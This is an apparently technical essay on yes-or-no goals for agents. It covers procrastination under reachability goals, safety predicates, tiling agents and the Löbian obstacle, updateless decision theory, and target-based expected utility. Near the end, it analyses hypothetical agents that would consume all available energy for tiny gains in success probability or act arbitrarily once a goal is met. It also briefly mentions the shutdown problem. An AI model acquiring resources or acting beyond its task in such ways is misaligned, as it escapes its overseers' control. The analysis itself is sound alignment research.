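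A predicate cannot rank a late success above an early one, since it assigns both the value true. The variant can still arise for predicate goals if waiting makes success more likely.

### Preserving the best success probability

Let V(h) be the *value* after a prefix h, the least upper bound of the success probabilities that policies can achieve from there. An action *preserves value* if the average of V after the action equals V before it. For "eventually Done", V is 1 in Waiting and Done, and 0 in Broken. From Waiting, the averages are:

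- rush: 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8
- careful: 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1 = 1
- idle: 1

Preserving value rules out rush but allows idle. Always-idle preserves value at every step and has success probability 0.

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies agents that must reach a target before they enter a forbidden region, such as an aircraft that must arrive without a collision. In the paper's terms, a policy is *thrifty* if it preserves value, and *equalizing* if the value it has not yet turned into success tends to 0. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing.

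The reason is a simple piece of bookkeeping. Under a thrifty policy, the average of V never changes. After n steps, each history that has reached the target contributes 1 to this average, and each of the others contributes the value it has left:

V(start) = Pr(target reached within n steps) + average value left elsewhere

As n grows, the first term tends to the success probability. The policy therefore achieves V(start) exactly when the second term tends to 0.

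| Policy | Done within n steps | Value left after n steps | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| always-careful | 1 − 0.9ⁿ | 0.9ⁿ | 1 |
| careful ten times, then idle | 0.65 (from n = 10) | 0.35 (from n = 10) | 0.65 |
| always-idle | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The problem remains even when V is calculated correctly. In the repair example, the value v of Waiting satisfies v = max(0.8, 0.1 + 0.9v, v), where the entries are for rush, careful and idle, in that order. The only solution between 0 and 1 is v = 1, which is the correct value. But careful and idle both attain the maximum, so the equation does not show which to choose. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that always picking a maximising action is optimal if every policy eventually enters either the target or the forbidden region. The repair example meets this condition only if the idle action is removed.

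A fixed deadline also helps. An agent that has to press the button by step 10 can wait nine times, but at step 10 it loses value unless it presses. A moving deadline may not help, because an agent that always plans ten steps ahead always has nine more opportunities to press, so it can put off pressing at every step.

In the repair example even a moving deadline works, because every careful attempt adds to the chance of success. With n steps left, the agent does best by being careful until the last step and then rushing, which succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2 · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Idling for a step lowers this probability. So an agent that always plans ten steps ahead makes a careful attempt every time and never reaches the rush planned for the last step.

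### Why safety goals are different

If G is a safety predicate, it is always enough for a policy π to preserve value at every step.

1. After a prefix that refutes G, the value is 0. After any other prefix it is at most 1.
2. Since π preserves value, the average of V after n steps is still V(start). By step 1, this average is at most the probability that the first n steps do not refute G. So the probability of being safe up to step n is at least V(start), for every n.
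3. A history satisfies a safety predicate exactly when none of its prefixes refutes it. The success probability is therefore the limit, as n grows, of the probability of being safe up to step n. By step 2, this limit is at least V(start).
4. No policy can do better than V(start), so π is a best policy.

Step 3 fails for "eventually Done". No prefix refutes that predicate, so under always-idle the probability of not having refuted it stays at 1, while the probability of success is 0. For "always not Broken", by contrast, idle and careful both preserve the value 1, and an agent can mix them in any way and still succeed with probability 1.

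The proof also shows why a fixed deadline prevents procrastination. A predicate with a fixed deadline, such as "Done within 22 attempts", is a safety predicate.

### When a best policy exists

If there are finitely many actions, then after each prefix one of them has the highest average value, and that average equals V. So at least one action preserves value after each prefix, whatever the predicate. An agent with a safety predicate only has to choose such an action every time. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the standard result for processes with countably many states.

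Another proof shows more clearly how safety and reachability differ. Say that a sequence of policies converges if the probability of each action after each prefix converges. The policies "idle n times, then rush" converge to always-idle as n grows. Their success probabilities behave very differently for the two predicates:

| Predicate | Idle n times, then rush | Limit: always-idle |
|---|---|---|
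| always not Broken | 0.8 for every n | 1 |
| eventually Done | 0.8 for every n | 0 |

For a safety predicate, the success probability is *upper semicontinuous* in the policy, meaning that it can jump up in the limit but never down. This is because the probability of being safe up to step n varies continuously with the policy, and the success probability is the greatest lower bound of these probabilities. If there are finitely many actions and countably many states, every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence. In particular, a sequence of policies whose success probabilities approach V(start) has a subsequence that converges to some policy. That policy succeeds with probability at least V(start), so it is a best policy.

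For reachability the jump is downward, and there may be no best policy. Suppose a repair needs glue to dry. In each round that the agent waits, wet glue dries with probability ½, but the agent cannot see whether it has dried. Starting the machine leads to Done if the glue is dry and to Broken if it is wet. An agent that waits n rounds and then starts the machine succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 0.5 for one round and about 0.999 for ten. The value is 1, but no policy achieves it, because any policy that might start the machine risks doing so while the glue is wet, and a policy that never starts it fails.

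One can also write this as a fully observed process whose state is the number of rounds so far, with infinitely many states and two actions in each. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) likewise notes that reachability can lack an optimal policy even when each state has finitely many actions.

The glue version is worse than the original paradox with the button, where preserving value merely allows the agent to wait forever. With the glue, the agent can preserve value at every step only by never starting the machine, because starting after n rounds lowers the value from 1 to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. But never starting has success probability 0, so the agent has to accept some loss, and the goal doesn't determine how much.

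Some policies always come as close to the value as one likes, because the value is a least upper bound. For reachability, these policies can also be simple. Kiefer and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Ornstein that for every ε > 0, a single deterministic memoryless policy comes within ε of the value from every state. In the glue example with ε = 0.001, "start the machine from round ten on" is such a policy.

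If the process has finitely many states and actions and the agent observes the state, every omega-regular predicate has a best policy. The proof uses *parity conditions*. A parity condition gives each state a number, called its colour, and is true of a history if the highest colour that appears infinitely often is even. As Kiefer and colleagues note, every parity condition on a finite process has a best policy that is deterministic and memoryless. An omega-regular predicate becomes a parity condition once the state also records the memory of a suitable finite automaton, so the original predicate has a best policy that needs only finite memory.

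Both remaining conditions are necessary:

- *The agent observes the state.* The glue is only ever wet or dry, so that process has finitely many states. If the agent could see the glue, it would wait until it was dry and succeed with probability 1.
- *The predicate is omega-regular.* Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step. The goal is that the agent presses a button after waiting some number n of steps, and that at least one of the next n tosses is heads. The success probability is again 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, although the process is finite and the agent sees everything. Checking this predicate requires counting without limit.

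Safety predicates are no longer guaranteed an optimal policy if the agent has infinitely many actions. In a version of an example from Kiefer and colleagues, an agent must run a machine every day. Each day it chooses a whole number i of checks, and the machine then breaks with probability 2⁻ⁱ. If the agent makes n + 1 checks on the first day, n + 2 on the second and so on, the total probability of a break is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The value is therefore 1, but no policy achieves it, since every choice on the first day carries some risk. If the agent has finite memory, its daily risk stays above some fixed level, so the machine eventually breaks with probability 1.

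Sometimes a best policy exists but needs infinite memory. Suppose the goal is to inspect the machine infinitely often while setting off an alarm only finitely often. An inspection after i steps of preparation sets off the alarm with probability 2⁻ⁱ. An agent that prepares for i steps before its i-th inspection expects at most one alarm in total, so it succeeds with probability 1. Kiefer and colleagues prove that, for a process of this kind, any agent with finite memory succeeds with probability 0, because it either stops inspecting or keeps setting off the alarm.

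### Survival goals

Designers of theoretical agents often give them a finite horizon, a last step after which nothing counts. Marcus Hutter considered the agent's lifespan the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal general agent. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers propose to remove this choice by giving agents a *repellor*, something to avoid, and scoring each action by the probability that the agent then avoids it forever. They call this a "liveness" score, although avoiding something forever is a safety predicate in this report's terms.

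The main example comes from insurance. A company receives premiums at a constant rate, claims arrive at random, and the company is ruined if its capital falls below zero. If it starts with capital of 1, receives premiums of 0.2 per unit of time, and faces claims that average 0.2 and arrive every 2 units of time on average, it has a 96% chance of never being ruined, so one can compare strategies by this probability without choosing a final date.

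For any single policy, the probability of reaching a target by time T also has a limit as T grows. Survival goals have an advantage when we look for the best policy. With finitely many actions, if policies that are best for longer and longer horizons converge, their limit is a best policy for surviving forever, by the semicontinuity argument above. This can fail for reaching a target. In the button example, waiting until the last moment and then pressing is a best policy for every finite horizon, but these policies converge to never pressing.

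An agent's shortfall in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score an agent can get there. Zimmermann and colleagues use the name *Gödel agent* for one that minimises its largest shortfall over a family of environments. Such an agent exists if the family of agents is finite, but an infinite family may contain only agents that come arbitrarily close, even with survival scores. Zimmermann and colleagues present negative goals as a complement to positive ones.

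### Agents that act on proofs

An agent might also choose its actions by proof instead of by calculating probabilities. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that take an action b only if they can prove "if I do b, then G". The goal G has to be a proposition because it appears as a sentence in the proof.

A "tiling" agent approves the construction of successors very similar to itself, with the same goal, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose proofs because an AI system might rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite carries a small risk of catastrophe, the risks add up, whereas a proof from true axioms adds no new risk. They compare their model to a chess program with unlimited computing power, which is nothing like a practical program, but writing one shows that you understand the problem. A commenter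 objected that so many other models of AI are possible that work on this one will probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a formal starting point at least lets people state exactly what it cannot do.

The model runs into difficulty when an agent that uses a formal theory T for its proofs considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

1. By inspecting the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor will do b only if T proves "b implies G".
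2. To conclude that the successor will achieve G, the agent also needs "if T proves that b implies G, then b does imply G", for every action b that the successor might take.
3. By Löb's theorem, which also drives the five-and-ten problem, T can prove the statement in step 2 for a given b only if it already proves "b implies G".
4. So if T proved that statement for every b, it would also prove that every action achieves G, including the bad ones.

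Because of the *Löbian obstacle*, the agent can trust its successor only about actions that the agent has already checked, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can deal with new situations.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares describe one way round the obstacle, giving each successor a weaker theory. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each later theory adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent with T₇ can trust a successor with T₆, and so on down to T₀. Such an agent can be rewritten only seven times, and Fallenstein and Soares do not consider the method very satisfactory.

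They find the same obstacle in the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that rewriting is better than carrying on. If it carries on, it remains a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a machine using one might by luck approve the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

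### Procrastination by proof

Adding an axiom that the agent's theory is trustworthy, to remove the obstacle, can make the agent wait forever, as Fallenstein and Soares show with the button. Their agent presses unless it can prove that waiting is just as good, and if it waits, it faces the same situation at the next step. It reasons: "Suppose I wait. At the next step, either I press, or I have found a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can wait." It finds the same argument at every step.

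A theory that proves its own consistency in this way is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the informal argument needs only that the agent trusts its successor's reasoning, so Fallenstein and Soares expect the problem to affect other kinds of agent too. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. They therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

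An endless chain of different theories, each of which trusts the next, can be consistent, but agents that use these theories still procrastinate. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem about such chains by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. To illustrate it with the button, suppose agent i uses theory Tᵢ and presses at step i unless Tᵢ proves that some later agent presses.

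1. Tᵢ can prove that either agent i + 1 presses or Tᵢ₊₁ proves that a still later agent does.
2. Tᵢ trusts Tᵢ₊₁, so in the second case a still later agent does press. Hence Tᵢ proves that some agent after i presses.
3. This is true for every i, so every agent waits, and nobody ever presses.

Each theory therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. By the theorem, such theories have only *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a model, someone presses the button, but only at a step numbered by one of these extra numbers, which comes after every ordinary step and so is never reached.

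Safety goals escape this problem as well. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs an endless chain of theories that prove only true statements about numbers. Each proves that the next is consistent, which is weaker than proving everything in it true. For a goal like "the world is never destroyed", consistency is enough:

1. Suppose the next theory proves that the world is never destroyed, but at some time t it is.
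2. If the world is computable, a finite calculation shows the destruction at time t.
3. The next theory can carry out this calculation too, so it also proves that the world is destroyed.
4. It then contradicts itself, but the present theory has proved that it is consistent. So the world is never destroyed.

The argument requires that a finite calculation can reveal any violation of the goal. No such calculation exists for "Someone eventually presses the button", because there is no particular time at which it can be seen to have failed. An agent that uses Fallenstein's chain can therefore approve endlessly many successors for a safety goal whose violations can be found by finite calculation, but the argument doesn't show that it can do the same for an "eventually" goal.

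### From proofs to probabilities

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically end procrastination. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult an oracle about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that themselves consult the oracle. Agent i must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise it may do anything. Suppose the oracle assigned a probability below 1 to "agent i or a later agent presses". The probability for the later agents alone would then also be below 1, so agent i would have to press, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle must therefore assign probability 1, at every step, to someone pressing. No agent is then required to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever does.

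One commenter on the post compares this to a proof by induction with no base case. A finite universe would supply one, because the last agent would have nobody to rely on. Another commenter doubts that infinite buck-passing can happen in real life and finds the paradox hard to take seriously. The reply is that a person sees immediately that someone has to press the button, so a theory that allows endless waiting fails to capture how people reason. The second commenter is right that no real agent waits forever, but a repair robot that doesn't know when its owner will scrap it can still do nothing until then.

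One suggested solution is to require that actions make almost no difference to utility if they come late enough, as is the case with discounting. "Eventually Done" does not meet this requirement. The requirement also implies that a civilisation that flourishes for some very long time and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever, and the discussion leaves open whether to accept that.

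*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling with agents that maximise expected utility. Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so the original obstacle need not arise. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. The paper proves results about two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT).

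UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. In a *fair* environment, results depend only on what the agent effectively does. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single choice at the start leaves no later decision to trust. They want a theorem that respects the *Vingean principle*, that an agent may have to trust a successor without being able to predict its actions.

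UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button and does not remember the first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows which round it is in and expects to choose red in the other one, it chooses red and gets only $5.

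Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself if such coordination problems are absent and several further assumptions hold. Each self-modification may change only one future response. The agent must also know that its later choices will follow its own decision rule, and it must be able to estimate how good those choices will be without knowing what they are. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the estimate is off by at most ε, no self-modification looks better by more than ε, so the proof does not amplify the error. The error remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards 0 as the agent learns.

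These theorems are about trust, but an agent that trusts itself can still procrastinate. UDT 1.1 presses the button because it compares whole policies, and "always wait" has an expected utility of 0. UDT 1.0 may fail to press it if it can see a clock. Each step is then a new observation, and an agent that is certain it will press later is indifferent between pressing now and waiting. It also has no reason to modify itself, since it already expects to succeed. Without a clock, every step looks the same, so deciding to wait once means waiting forever, and UDT 1.0 presses the button.

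Demski and colleagues expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in more realistic theorems, especially for agents that learn. An agent that permanently changes itself never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences, so it cannot learn from experience whether the change was good.

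## Predicates compared with utility functions over histories

If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, a predicate G becomes a utility function over histories. Its expected utility under a policy is

1 · Pr(G is true) + 0 · Pr(G is false) = Pr(G is true),

which is the success probability. An agent that maximises its success probability therefore maximises an expected utility. This fits the view of agents in economics and game theory, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as a world model together with a utility function over trajectories. A predicate goal is the special case in which the utility function has only two values. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, expected-utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, and this includes a ranking with two levels.

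Ranking lotteries by their success probability also satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

- *Completeness and transitivity.* Any two success probabilities are comparable, and the order of numbers is transitive.
- *Independence.* If lottery A is at least as good as B, this stays true when we mix each of them with the same lottery C in the same proportions. The success probability of a mixture is the weighted average of those of its parts, so C adds the same amount to both sides.
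- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. With success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an even mixture of A and C does this.

Continuity in this sense concerns only the mixing of lotteries. The stronger condition in Lopez-Wild's theorem also concerns how close histories are to one another, and "eventually Done" violates it.

A predicate can replace a utility function only if the function has at most two values. Suppose U equals a on the histories that satisfy G and a smaller number b on the rest. Then U = b + (a − b) · G, so U and G rank all policies the same way.

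### All 1,000 patients

Suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments for 1,000 patients. Treatment A is certain to save exactly 999 of them. Treatment B saves all 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise saves nobody. If the goal is "all 1,000 patients survive", A has success probability 0 and B has 0.01, so the agent chooses B, which saves 10 patients on average.

A lower threshold has the same problem. With the goal "at least 999 patients survive", the agent chooses A, but it would prefer a 1% chance of 999 survivors to a guaranteed 998, and it is indifferent to whether the last patient lives.

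These preferences are consistent, and in some cases they are right. If a rocket has 1,000 parts and fails unless all of them work, 999 working parts are worth no more than none. Such preferences resemble what the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, in which people look for an option that meets an "aspiration level" instead of the best option. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents satisficing with a utility function that is 1 above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and formalises it in the proof language Lean. But a hospital needs a utility function with more than two values, because saving some patients is better than saving none.

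### Recovering degrees with a hidden draw

A predicate can express degrees if the model contains extra randomness. Let U be any utility function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the environment also contains a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which the agent can't observe or influence and which affects nothing else. Let the predicate be "x is at most U(history)".

**Theorem.** Under every policy, the success probability of this predicate equals the expected value of U.

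1. The agent cannot observe x, so its actions do not depend on x. The responses of the environment do not depend on x either. The original history h and the draw x are therefore independent.
2. Given h, the probability that x is at most U(h) is U(h), because x is uniform and U(h) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The success probability is the average of U(h) over all histories, which is the expected utility.

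To fit the definition of a predicate goal, x has to be part of the history. For example, the environment can toss a hidden coin at every step, with the tosses read as the binary digits of x. This keeps a finite set of states finite.

Let U be the share of patients who survive. Treatment A now has success probability 0.999 and treatment B has 0.01, so the agent chooses A. In effect, someone secretly picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the agent succeeds if at least that many patients survive.

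The same method works for the three-valued utility in the repair example (10 for Done, 0 for endless waiting and −5 for Broken). Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives 1 for Done, 1/3 for endless waiting and 0 for Broken. The predicate is true if the machine ends up Done, or if it waits forever and x is at most 1/3. Always-rush has success probability 0.8, always-careful has 1 and always-idle has 1/3. Converting these probabilities back to the original scale gives 7, 10 and 0, the expected utilities from the first section.

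Decision theorists found this equivalence in the 1990s. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that the expected utility of a lottery is the probability that it matches or beats an independent random target. The utility of an outcome is the probability that the target is no better than that outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. They build the random target from a uniform draw on the interval from 0 to 1, kept separate from the states that the agent's decisions are about. If an agent obeys Savage's axioms, an observer cannot tell from its choices whether it maximises expected utility or the probability of meeting a random target.

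This is less surprising given how analysts measure utilities. They ask for the probability p at which a person is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The outcome's utility is p, and the hidden draw supplies an event with that probability.

The target's meaning in ordinary life is less clear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, a minimum acceptable level that the agent does not know exactly, or a standard of what it is fair to expect. They find none of these completely convincing.

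The target does explain risk aversion simply. Suppose the utility of saving a share of the patients is the square root of that share. Saving 250 of 1,000 patients for certain is then as good as an even chance of saving everyone or no one. In terms of targets, there is a 50% probability that the requirement is 250 survivors or fewer. A risk-averse agent thinks the requirement is probably low, so it prefers a safe, modest result to a gamble on a large one.

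The construction shows that the yes-or-no form does not limit which bounded utilities an agent can pursue. Choosing a utility is no easier, because the predicate contains all of U, and checking the predicate still requires computing U to the precision needed for x.

### Why the draw must stay hidden

Suppose the agent sees x before it chooses a treatment. If x is above 0.999, only treatment B can succeed, so the agent chooses B. Otherwise it chooses A. Its success probability rises from 0.999 to 0.99901, but the expected number of survivors falls from 999 to about 998.

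The damage is much greater if the agent can choose how many patients to save. When it sees that 5 survivors are enough, it has no reason to save the other 995. An agent that always saves exactly the required number succeeds with certainty but saves only 500.5 patients on average. If the agent could also change x, it could set x to 0 and succeed without treating anyone, just as the repair agent could cover its light with a green filter. Revealing x does no harm once the agent can no longer affect the utility of the history.

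Castagnoli and Li Calzi also study benchmarks that depend on the lottery under evaluation. The resulting preferences can violate the independence axiom, in which case expected utility no longer describes them. Bordley and LiCalzi see a practical use for such benchmarks. An investor may be satisfied with a given return when inflation is low but not when it is high, so two portfolios with the same distribution of returns can have different chances of meeting the target. In their example, measuring returns and targets after inflation can make them independent again. A utility function over whole histories can avoid this problem, because the history can include inflation.

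### Unbounded utilities

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the construction works only for bounded utilities. It excludes, for example, a utility of 2ⁿ for a repair at attempt n. One could rescale an unbounded utility to fit between 0 and 1, for instance by replacing U with U/(1 + U). This keeps the order of the histories but changes the agent's preferences between gambles. Under U, the agent prefers an even chance of 3 or 0, with an expected utility of 1.5, to a certain 1, but after rescaling it prefers the certain outcome, because the gamble's expected utility is now 0.375 and the certain outcome's is 0.5.

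How much this matters depends on whether unbounded utilities are reasonable. Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, so anyone who accepts them loses nothing. Castagnoli and Li Calzi argue that unbounded utilities lead to lotteries with infinite expected utility, which the agent cannot fully rank. They treat such functions as convenient shortcuts that become ordinary benchmarks once we restrict the outcomes to a bounded range. People who think that twice as many lives saved is always twice as good will see this restriction as a drawback.

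### Several goals at once

Suppose the machine's owner would like a repair at the first step ("next Done") and also wants the machine repaired eventually. Always-rush is better for the first goal and always-careful for the second.

If the conjunction is the single predicate, a late repair counts as total failure, so the agent rushes. A *weighted sum* gives each goal a weight and adds up the weights of the goals achieved. Its expected value is the weighted sum of the separate success probabilities, even if the goals are correlated. If the weights add up to 1, a hidden draw again turns the sum into one predicate. Each goal is drawn with probability equal to its weight, and the agent succeeds if it achieves the drawn goal.

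Under *strict priorities*, also called a lexicographic order, the agent compares policies by the more important goal and considers the other only to break ties. Alternatively, it can maximise the probability of achieving one goal while keeping the probability of achieving the other above a threshold. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) studies thresholds and strict priorities together with a condition that must hold on every possible history.

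| Rule | Best policy | Next Done | Eventually Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight on speed below 2/9 | always-careful | 0.1 | 1 |
| weight on speed above 2/9 | always-rush | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| eventual repair first, then speed | always-careful | 0.1 | 1 |
| speed first, then eventual repair | always-rush | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| eventual repair at least 0.9, then speed | toss a coin once between always-rush and always-careful | 0.45 | 0.9 |

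Strict priorities violate the continuity axiom. An agent might care first about whether a machine is eventually repaired, and only then about how quickly. It prefers a certain quick repair to a certain slow one, and prefers both to a machine that is never repaired. Any mixture of the quick repair and no repair leaves some chance that the machine stays broken, so the agent ranks it below the slow repair, however small that chance is. Continuity requires some mixture to be exactly as good as the slow repair, and none is, so neither a single real-valued utility nor a hidden draw can represent this order. In practice the lower goal has hardly any influence, because the agent will not give up even a one-in-a-billion chance of eventual repair for any gain in speed.

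*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a strict order with two levels for the shutdown problem, the problem of building a useful agent that lets people switch it off. The paper argues that an agent would have trouble learning an ordinary additive utility for this purpose from people's choices. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) build priorities into the goal language. Their formulas can express a first choice and a fallback, and each finite history gets a dissatisfaction score.

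Weighted sums miss interactions between goals. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth little separately, so the pair needs its own weight. Bordley and LiCalzi handle interactions by combining targets with "and" and "or". In their example, a house is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if both its location and its facilities are satisfactory. If a house meets these three targets independently with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, it is worth buying with probability 1 − 0.5 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.7.

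However, some utility functions of several attributes have no equivalent formulation with a separate target for each attribute, according to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*. The hidden draw avoids this problem because it sets one target for the overall utility.

### Goals with other things equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) reject treating a goal as a two-valued utility function. Their main example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get bananas but wait a long time for them, find them poor or slip on a peel, or it might have no bananas but win the lottery. Many outcomes that satisfy the goal are worse than many that do not. A monkey that attended only to bananas would often act badly, yet its behaviour would be perfectly rational under a two-valued utility function.

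The problem gets worse with several goals, as Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved. Read a goal *absolutely* if every outcome that satisfies it is at least as good as every outcome that does not. If an agent has several logically independent goals of this kind, it can distinguish at most total success, partial success and total failure. The patients show why. Let there be one goal for each patient's survival, and compare these two outcomes:

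1. Only patient 1 survives.
2. Everyone except patient 1 survives.

The goal for patient 1 makes outcome 1 at least as good as outcome 2. The goal for patient 2 makes outcome 2 at least as good as outcome 1. The agent must therefore be indifferent between 1 survivor and 999.

Wellman and Doyle propose that a goal is something the agent prefers *other things equal*. They describe each outcome by whether it satisfies a proposition and by its other features. The proposition is a goal if, whenever two outcomes share all the other features, the one that satisfies it is at least as good. The monkey prefers bananas to no bananas given the same wait, the same falls and the same lottery result. With several goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and the remaining features are the same. So saving patients 1 to 999 is at least as good as saving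 patients 1 to 998, but these goals alone do not rank saving only patient 1 against saving everyone except patient 1.

This reading fits everyday speech better, but it has difficulties of its own:

- *It gives only a partial ranking.* An agent that has to choose between saving one group of patients and saving another needs further information about how much each goal matters.
- *It depends on how we describe outcomes.* Someone likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather, so wearing one is not a goal if "raincoat" and "rain" are separate features. Now list "raincoat and no rain" and "no raincoat and no rain" as features instead of "rain". In dry weather these features determine whether the person wears the coat, so the coat can vary with other things equal only in the rain, and wearing it becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for the more basic goal, such as staying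 dry.
- *Goals do not always divide into parts.* Someone may like wearing both shoes best, no shoes next and a single shoe least. Wearing both is then a goal, but wearing the left shoe is not. A planner that splits a conjunction into separate subgoals can therefore pursue things that nobody wants.

The objection is convincing against anyone who treats a stated goal such as "have bananas" as a complete account of what an agent should want. It is weaker against predicate goals in general, because a designer can write a more detailed predicate or use the hidden draw. Wellman and Doyle also complain that goals give no guidance when no plan is certain to achieve them, but ranking plans by their probability of success solves this. They say that the right measure of an intermediate position in chess is the probability of achieving the goal, though draws and the wider tournament also matter to them.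 They are still right that a goal cannot choose between two plans that are both certain to achieve it.

### Would the agent stop?

A yes-or-no goal does not by itself make an agent stop once it has succeeded. When the machine is Done and the agent can see it, "eventually Done" has success probability 1 whatever happens next, so every action is equally good. The agent might idle, or it might demolish the workshop. To make it stop, the designer has to add a rule for ties, such as "if nothing improves the success probability, idle".

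An agent that is uncertain of its success may never reach such a tie. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI system whose goal is that at least one car is painted pink. The system prefers a 0.9999 probability of success to a 0.999 probability. If for every plan there is another that uses a little more energy and makes success slightly more likely, the system will prefer to use all the energy it can get. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* makes the same point about an agent that keeps testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, even though the benefit of each further test shrinks steeply.

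Suppose a repair agent thinks there is a 0.09 chance that the machine is still faulty, and each inspection finds and fixes a remaining fault with probability 0.9. The chance of a fault falls to 0.009, then to 0.0009, but it never reaches 0, so another inspection always helps. If the utility function instead gives 1 for a working machine and subtracts 0.001 for each inspection, the agent stops after two. The first inspection raises the chance that the machine works by 0.081 and the second by 0.0081, but a third would raise it by only 0.00081, which is less than the 0.001 subtracted.

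Whether the argument applies depends on the environment model. In the original repair example, the agent sees the state, and always-careful reaches Done with probability 1, so extra resources can't improve its chances. An agent with a realistic model of the world will be at least slightly uncertain about nearly everything, so the argument applies unless effort is penalized or reduces the chance of success in some other way.

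Safety goals are never finished, because no prefix confirms "always not Broken". If only the agent can break the machine, the agent can succeed with probability 1 by idling forever. If accidents can also break it, the machine eventually breaks with probability 1 when the risk stays above any fixed positive level, even 0.01% a year, as with the daily checks in the previous section. Protection that only holds the risk at such a level therefore leaves the probability of success at 0, the same as no protection. So this goal gives the agent a reason to keep improving its protection forever. Adding a deadline, as in "the machine does not break this year", removes that reason.

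### Accepting any policy above a threshold

An agent could accept any policy with a success probability of at least, for example, 0.95, instead of maximising that probability. In the repair example, it could be careful 29 times and then idle forever, which succeeds with probability 0.953. Always-careful is also acceptable, but always-rush is not. The rule works even when no best policy exists, as in the drying glue example.

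Arbital objects that the rule permits mild effort but does not exclude extreme effort, since a policy that consumes every available resource to reach 0.99999 also passes. The agent's behavior then depends on how it chooses among the acceptable policies. If it takes the first one it finds, its behavior depends on the order of the search.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* also raises the worry that the agent could never be fully certain it had reached the required probability. This is a problem only if the agent treats reaching the threshold as a further fact to verify. If the threshold applies to the probability that the agent calculates from its own model, doubts about its sensors or memory lower that probability, and a policy with a calculated probability of 0.96 still passes. An agent that is unsure of its own calculations would need some margin above the threshold.

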